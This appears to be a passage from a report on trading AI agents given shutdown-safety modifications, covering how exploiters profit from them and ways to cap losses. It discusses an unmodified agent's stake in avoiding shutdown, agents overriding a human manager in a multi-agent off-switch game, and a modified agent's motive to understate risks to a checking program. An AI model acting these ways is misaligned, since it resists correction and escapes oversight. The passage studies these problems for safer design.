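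Competition can discourage exploiters from looking for a weakness. Suppose it costs $50,000 to work out how an agent values long leases, and a lone exploiter could then make $90,000 from it. If two exploiters work this out, they bid against each other for the leases until little profit remains, and neither recovers its $50,000. An exploiter that expects a rival may therefore stay away, but one that is confident of being alone will go ahead. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models a related contest between types of trader, in which differences in the costs and other obstacles each type faces help determine whether less rational traders survive.

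Anonymity protects an agent when exploiters can't tell its orders from everyone else's. Suppose an exploiter posts a price at which it makes $5 on each of the agent's orders but loses 30 cents on each order from well-informed traders. If one order in 20 comes from the agent, the exploiter loses $5.70 on the other 19, for a net loss of 70 cents. If it could identify the agent, as the Norwegian traders identified Timber Hill's program, it could trade only with the agent and make $5 on each order. Anonymity doesn't protect the agent from market selection, however, because an investor with correct beliefs gains wealth relative to the agent without having to identify it.

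### Many copies of one agent

Unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out, but copies of one model all make the same mistake. If a thousand equally wealthy agents have beliefs scattered evenly around 80%, the contract still costs about 80 cents. If they are all copies that bet as if the probability were 90%, and together they own half the money in the market, it costs 85 cents.

Copies also make exploitation more worthwhile. Nobody would spend $50,000 to learn the rule of an agent that loses $90 a year, but a thousand copies would together lose $90,000 a year. The copies gain and lose money at the same time, so a company that runs them can't rely on one copy's gains to cover another's losses. Each time the event fails to happen, every copy's wealth halves relative to a correct investor's.

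When copies own most of the wealth in a market, they lose it slowly because the other side has little money to bet against them. Suppose they own $99 million and a correct investor owns $1 million. The contract costs 89.9 cents, and the correct investor makes an average of about $108,000 in the next round, which is only 0.1% of the copies' wealth. The correct investor typically takes about 100 rounds to catch up. Each side then has $50 million, and the copies lose an average of almost $1 million a round.

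Shared mistakes can also deter exploiters. In De Long and colleagues' model, noise traders' opinions change together, which makes prices riskier for everyone. When new investors imitate whichever strategy has recently earned more, noise traders' share of the market tends to grow if it is already above a certain level and shrink if it is below. Principals who choose an AI model by its recent returns might behave in the same way. But noise traders' share can grow like this only if their opinions are optimistic on average and hard to predict. A safety modification that makes every copy pessimistic in the same way each day meets neither condition.

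### Accounts that the owner refills

A market removes a losing agent only by using up its money. Friedman recognised in 1953 that a business could survive persistent losses if somebody kept adding outside resources. De Long and colleagues similarly note that noise traders can keep affecting prices as long as new ones keep arriving, even if nobody imitates them.

Refilling an account also removes the limit on what its owner can lose. Suppose an agent has $100,000 and buys 100,000 contracts a day at 89 cents each that are worth 80 cents on average. If the contracts cover many unrelated events, the agent loses close to $9,000 a day. Without refills, it would soon have to trade less, and it could never lose more than $100,000. If its owner restores the balance every evening, the agent loses about $2.25 million over 250 trading days. An exploiter who expects the refills to continue could therefore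 spend far more than the account's balance on discovering the agent's rule.

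## Ways to bound the losses

The only limit the market sets on an agent's losses is that its account runs out of money, and a principal who keeps refilling the account removes that limit. The simplest protection is to decide in advance how much the agent can lose in total. Other methods change how the agent trades, or rely on brokers, exchanges and courts. Some of them would bring back the danger that the safety modification removed.

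### Budgets and position caps

An agent that can't borrow and must pay in full for everything it buys can't lose more than the money in its account. This holds against any exploiter, as long as nobody refills the account.

An agent that sells promises also needs a position cap. The agent that sold crash cover at $2.50 could lose $97.50 on each contract, so a cap of 1,000 contracts limits its loss to $97,500. A cap on the number of shares doesn't limit the loss on short sales, where the agent sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, because a share price can rise without limit.

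A cap blocks good trades as well as bad ones, but it doesn't change the agent's objective or beliefs, so it preserves the safety property. The cap should only stop new trades. If it also makes the agent sell what it already holds, it becomes a floor like the one the portfolio insurers used, and an exploiter can push the price down to trigger the sales.

Some known attacks have exact fixes, such as low swap regret for learning bidders and the memory rule for agents with gaps in their preferences. A budget also limits the damage from unforeseen attacks.

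### Hanson's market maker

An agent that posts prices for anyone to trade at can use a formula with a built-in maximum loss. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, designed one for prediction markets. Suppose the agent sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and others that pay $1 if it doesn't, and has sold q₁ and q₂ of them. It keeps track of the quantity

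C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The designer chooses b. With b = 100 and a starting price of 50 cents, a single buyer of the first contract would face these terms:

| Contracts bought | Buyer pays | Price afterwards | Agent's loss if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $62.01 | 73 cents | $37.99 |
| 200 | $143.38 | 88 cents | $56.62 |
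| 500 | $431.36 | 99 cents | $68.64 |

The loss never exceeds 100 × ln 2, or $69.31, however many contracts people buy. With N outcomes that start at equal prices, the limit is b × ln N.

The figures for 200 contracts match an earlier example, in which Forethought's risk-averse AI, with α at 0.01, would sell a half-chance of $200 for no less than $143.38. Chen and Pennock (2012) explain why in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*. They studied market makers that set prices to keep their own expected utility constant, and proved that one with Forethought's type of utility function follows Hanson's formula, with b equal to 1/α. A risk-neutral market maker of this kind has no maximum loss.

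Hanson's formula would also have defeated the Norwegian day traders, who relied on small purchases to raise the price of their whole holding. Under the formula, the total traders pay depends only on the starting and final prices, so someone who buys and then sells everything back makes nothing if nobody else trades in between.

A bad starting price raises the limit on the agent's losses but doesn't remove it. If an agent with utility indifference starts crash contracts at 2.4 cents when they are worth 10 cents, its largest possible loss is $373, compared with $230 from the correct price. Informed traders would buy about 150 contracts, until the price reached 10 cents, and the agent would lose $6.94 on average, which is b times the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the agent's. Without the formula, it lost an average of $7.50 on every $100 of cover, with no limit on the number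 of sales. The agent must keep to the formula's price even when it values the contracts at less. The limit also applies separately to each market, so an agent that opened a new market at 2.4 cents every trading day would lose about $1,740 a year on average.

The formula includes no margin, so the agent should expect to lose money to informed traders. Prediction-market operators accept this as the cost of a good forecast, but a trading agent's principal would probably add a fee. A larger b lets people trade more without moving the price much, but it also raises the maximum loss. At b = 1,000, buying 100 contracts raises the price from 50 cents to only 52.5, but the agent can lose up to $693. Chen and Pennock proved that if two market makers have the same maximum loss, neither can have smaller price movements than the other at every price.

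The agent can reduce the amount it offers as information comes out, for instance before an announcement. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) shows that the original loss limit still holds if the agent does this correctly. Designers should check any other variation carefully, because *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) describes a closely related formula with unlimited losses.

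### The logical-induction criterion

The logical-induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues covers a much wider range of trading strategies, but its guarantee is weaker. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices at which anyone may buy or sell. The agent meets the criterion if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. (A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.) An agent that always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would fail, because a trader could buy a share every day and collect $1 per share once a proof appeared.

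The algorithm meets the criterion by simulating a firm that combines all such traders. Each trader has a budget, and those later in the list get much smaller weights. Every day, the algorithm chooses prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The firm can gain at most $1 in total, and its losing traders can cost it at most $2, so no trader can contribute more than $3 to the firm's profit. But the hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $10, has a weight of only 1 in 2^110, so its own profit could reach 3 × 2^110 dollars, or about $4 × 10^33.

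The criterion also sets no deadline. An agent could quote absurd prices for a million days and still meet the criterion, because nobody can make an infinite profit in a finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long the agent will take to become nearly certain of it. They also describe their algorithm as impractical.

The criterion also doesn't constrain how an agent uses its beliefs, so an agent with utility indifference could meet it and still sell crash cover at $2.50.

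### Borrowing the market's judgement

An agent can check its own valuations against market prices, refusing to buy for more than other sellers are asking or to sell for less than other buyers are offering. This blocks two-sided arbitrage because the exploiter can't reverse the trade elsewhere at a better price. The agent with a three-year horizon would no longer sell a $200 bond for $28.

The rule needs an up-to-date price that the exploiter can't easily move. Blockchain pools lost money because their prices were out of date, and many leases and private loans have no market price. The rule also makes the agent give up trades in which its own judgement is better than the market's, and it doesn't stop the agent from trading too much. An agent with utility indifference sees a profit in selling crash cover even at the correct price, so it still needs a position cap.

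The safety property still holds if market prices only restrict which trades the agent may make. If the agent also used the market's odds of a shutdown in its plans, it could again have a reason to change those odds.

A counterparty's eagerness to bet is also information. In an example from the online post *Bets and updating*, a stranger offers you a bet on an election you consider a toss-up. You win $20 if one candidate wins and lose $10 if the other does. The bet seems to be worth $5 on average, but the stranger may know more than you do. If you think there is more than a one in three chance that the stranger already knows you will lose, you should refuse.

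The post also warns against reacting too strongly. Someone who changes their mind whenever a stranger offers a five-cent bet is hard to beat at betting but easy to fool. An exploiter could lose five cents to move an agent's price and then make a large trade at the new price, much as the Norwegian traders did. According to a comment on the post, bookmakers limit well-informed customers to small bets and then adjust their odds. Hanson's formula protects the agent in a similar way, because moving the price further means risking more money.

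Learning from counterparties helps only when the agent lacks information. An agent with utility indifference already knows how likely a crash is, so an eager buyer of crash cover tells it nothing that would change its price.

### Refusing contracts linked to the trigger

Designers could instead ban contracts that the agent would misprice. For an agent with utility indifference, a simple test is the ratio of the agent's price to the fair price. This ratio was about 0.25 for crash cover. It might be 0.99 for cover against a shipping delay, because a delay hardly affects the chance of a button press. Designers could permit only contracts that the agent would price within 5% of the fair price.

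A separate program should apply the test, because the agent expects to profit from the banned contracts and so has a reason to understate their connection with shutdown. The program needs an estimate of how operators behave in a crisis, which is hard to make before one happens. The ban also deprives the principal of crash insurance, which may be the insurance it needs most. But the ban should make the agent safer, because it removes many of the bets that an outsider could use to give the agent a stake in whether its shutdown button is pressed.

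### Randomising and announcing forced trades

Keeping a trigger secret gives an agent limited protection. In the earlier example of a forced sale, an exploiter made $5,000 by selling 500 shares to set off the agent's trigger at $95. If the agent instead picks a secret trigger at random between $90 and $95, the exploiter can keep selling until the agent sells. With a trigger of $92, the exploiter sells 800 shares and makes $8,000, because it has more shares to buy back after the agent's sale pushes the price down by $10. Secrecy deters only exploiters who can't afford the larger sale.

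Selling at a random time works better, because the exploiter must wait for the sale and the price may rise in the meantime. However, this doesn't cap the loss, and the delay weakens a safety rule meant to get the agent out of danger quickly.

The evidence from the oil fund suggests that announcing a sale can attract buyers. But if an agent announces the trigger in advance, exploiters learn how far to push the price. The agent could avoid this by keeping the trigger secret and announcing the sale to everyone once it is certain to happen.

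### A guaranteed minimum against any opponent

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can always guarantee a minimum average result, known in game theory as the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random a third of the time guarantees an average of zero, but it also wins nothing on average from an opponent who always plays rock.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, designed strategies that can profit from some weak opponents without risking the value of the game, which is the average payoff a player can guarantee. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that the agent keeps a running total of "gifts", which are losses that an opponent takes by playing badly against the safe strategy. After receiving gifts worth $3, the agent can switch to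 a riskier strategy that might lose $3 on average and still get the guaranteed payoff overall, even against the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who always plays rock gives no gifts, because the safe strategy is to play at random and every move breaks even against it on average.

The 2015 algorithms require an exact solution of the game, which is impractical for games as large as no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini's version starts from an approximate solution and guarantees only that solution's worst-case result. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) allows every strategy to fall short of a guaranteed value by a set amount per game. An allowance of $1 would therefore permit a total loss of $250, on average, over 250 games.

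A no-regret learner would soon beat the player who always chooses rock, but its possible loss to a strong opponent grows with the square root of the number of rounds. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for symmetric games that limits the expected loss to a constant and still wins steadily against opponents with a fixed weakness. The method mixes the safe strategy with a learning algorithm, and doubles the learner's share whenever the safe strategy has done clearly worse than an alternative. In 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the learner's share would start at about 0.2%, and the total expected loss would be at most the difference between the best and worst results in a single round.

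For a trading agent, the obvious safe strategy is to stay out of the market. But Müller and colleagues cite a proof by Lattimore that applies when the safe strategy is a single fixed action and the agent sees only the results of its own choices. Under those conditions, the agent cannot both cap its losses at a fixed amount and learn to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy. To do both, it would need to know what its other options would have earned. It can often work this out from public prices, but not in private negotiations.

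Real markets also have many participants, and trade can benefit both sides. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) cites a 2008 proof that finding the guaranteed minimum is NP-hard in such games with three or more players, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. Like the swap-regret remedy, these strategies let a myopic agent stay myopic. For an agent with utility indifference, designers must calculate the minimum in the principal's dollars, because some losses don't reduce the agent's own utility.

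### Handing the trading to an unmodified agent

An unmodified trading agent would charge $10 for crash cover and refuse $28 for the bond. The principal would lose no more than with the benchmark, but the agent would still have the motives that the safety modification was meant to remove. If it earns $1,000 a day and expects to run for another 100 days, avoiding a shutdown is worth up to $100,000 to it. The principal could reduce this figure to $1,000 by starting a new agent every morning and judging it only on that day's profit. But that agent would be myopic, so it might take on a ruinous debt due the next day.

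Delegating only the valuation is safer. A separate program estimates the cover's value at $10, and a fixed rule stops the modified agent from selling it for less. Because the program can't trade or spend money, it has little opportunity to resist shutdown. The protection depends on how accurate the program's forecasts are. Designers should also build the program themselves, because an agent with utility indifference has no reason to make it obey a shutdown command.

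### Two agents that stop waiting for approval

Agents that are each safe on their own can still cause a problem when used together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies agents that defer to a human because they are unsure what the human wants. Each agent can act immediately, wait for approval or switch itself off. Waiting is useful because the human will probably stop a harmful action.

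In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. The manager knows how profitable each campaign would be but sometimes makes mistakes, and would approve a campaign worth 1 unit only 73% of the time. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn an average of 0.48 units and the other to lose 0.48, and is quite unsure of both figures. If the other agent is off, each prefers to wait, which it values at 0.49, slightly more than launching. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40% for the first and 60% for the second. Each cell gives the value that agent 1 and then agent 2 expects:

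| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, with an expected result of 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both override the manager, although by their own estimates both would have done better if both had waited. Each launches to avoid the risk that the manager might run only the other campaign.

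Agrawal and colleagues proved that this can't happen when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Markets often break this condition. In the earlier share example, one agent can sell 500 shares for $48,750, but two agents that each sell 500 receive $95,000 in total instead of $97,500, because each sale lowers the price for the other.

An exploiter could also break the condition deliberately. With the same uncertainty and the same manager, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth up to 0.5 units. Suppose two agents each expect their action to be worth 0.4, and their results would otherwise add up. If a counterparty offers a bonus of 0.15 when both act, each agent that expects the other to act values its own action at 0.55 and stops waiting.

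The result covers two agents that serve one principal, choose at the same time and can't communicate. Their deference comes from uncertainty about the human's wishes, so the proof doesn't directly apply to utility indifference or the other safety modifications. The result does mean a principal should test a modified agent together with its trading partner, since separate tests could miss the problem.

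### Brokers, exchanges and courts

Some protection comes from outside the agent. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to check orders before sending them and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that break price or size limits, or that look like duplicates. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so the agent can't relax them.

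The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, under its MiFID II directive, require similar checks and two further controls. The first is a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel all its unfilled orders. The second switches off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a staff member turns it back on. This limit could stop an exploiter from repeating the same trade hundreds of times, but only if it is low enough.

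None of these controls tests whether a trade is wise. An order to sell $10 of cover for $2.50 can pass every size and credit check, and a price check blocks it only if the broker has a reliable market price. A kill function cancels orders but doesn't undo completed trades, so the principal would still owe any claims on cover already sold. The rules also don't apply to most private contracts, such as leases, or to trades an agent makes directly with a blockchain pool.

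Exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards. American exchanges may cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, which have an obvious mistake in a term such as the price or number of shares. EU exchanges must be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases. Neither power helps much against an exploiter who takes a small profit many times at plausible prices. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the roughly 150 stocks affected.

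Manipulation law covers exploiters who mislead the market. The US bans spoofing, and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits trades and orders that give false signals or hold a price at an artificial level. Norway adopted that regulation after its Supreme Court acquitted the two day traders, so a similar case might now end differently. But the regulation exempts trades that are made for a legitimate reason and follow accepted market practice. An exploiter who accepts an agent's bad price without creating a false impression is unlikely to be breaking these laws.

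### A policy for one agent

Suppose a principal wants to use an agent with the simplest form of utility indifference, and is willing to risk about $70,000 over its lifetime. The principal could divide the money into three accounts and never refill them:

| Activity | Rule | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Buying listed shares and bonds | Pay in full, at market prices | $40,000 |
| Selling insurance cover | Charge at least the market price, set aside $100 for each $100 contract, and sell only contracts that pass the ratio test | $20,000 |
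| Quoting prices on up to 50 events that pass the ratio test | Use Hanson's formula with b = 100, starting from market prices between 10 and 90 cents | 50 × $230.26 = $11,513 |
| Borrowing, short sales and private contracts | Forbidden | $0 |

The agent can lose at most $71,513, including trading fees if they come out of the same accounts. The broker enforces the rules for listed shares and bonds, and a separate program enforces the others. If the operators press the shutdown button, the broker cancels any open orders but sells nothing, so an exploiter can't use the button to force a sale. The money set aside for insurance claims stays in its account until the contracts expire.

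Most of the $71,513 is ordinary market risk that an unmodified agent would also face. If the starting prices on the 50 events are accurate, the agent's expected loss to better-informed traders is at most $69.31 per event, or about $3,466 in total. The agent will probably spend the whole $40,000 on shares, because it plans for a future without a button press, in which crashes are rare and shares look cheap. The cap protects the principal here, because the agent can buy too many shares even at the market price.

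The policy leaves the correcting term unchanged, so the agent still has no reason to resist shutdown. Its main drawback is that it rules out some business, including crash insurance and long leases. The maximum loss also applies to each agent separately, so a hundred copies could lose about $7.2 million, much of it at the same time. A company that runs many copies therefore needs a cap for the whole group.
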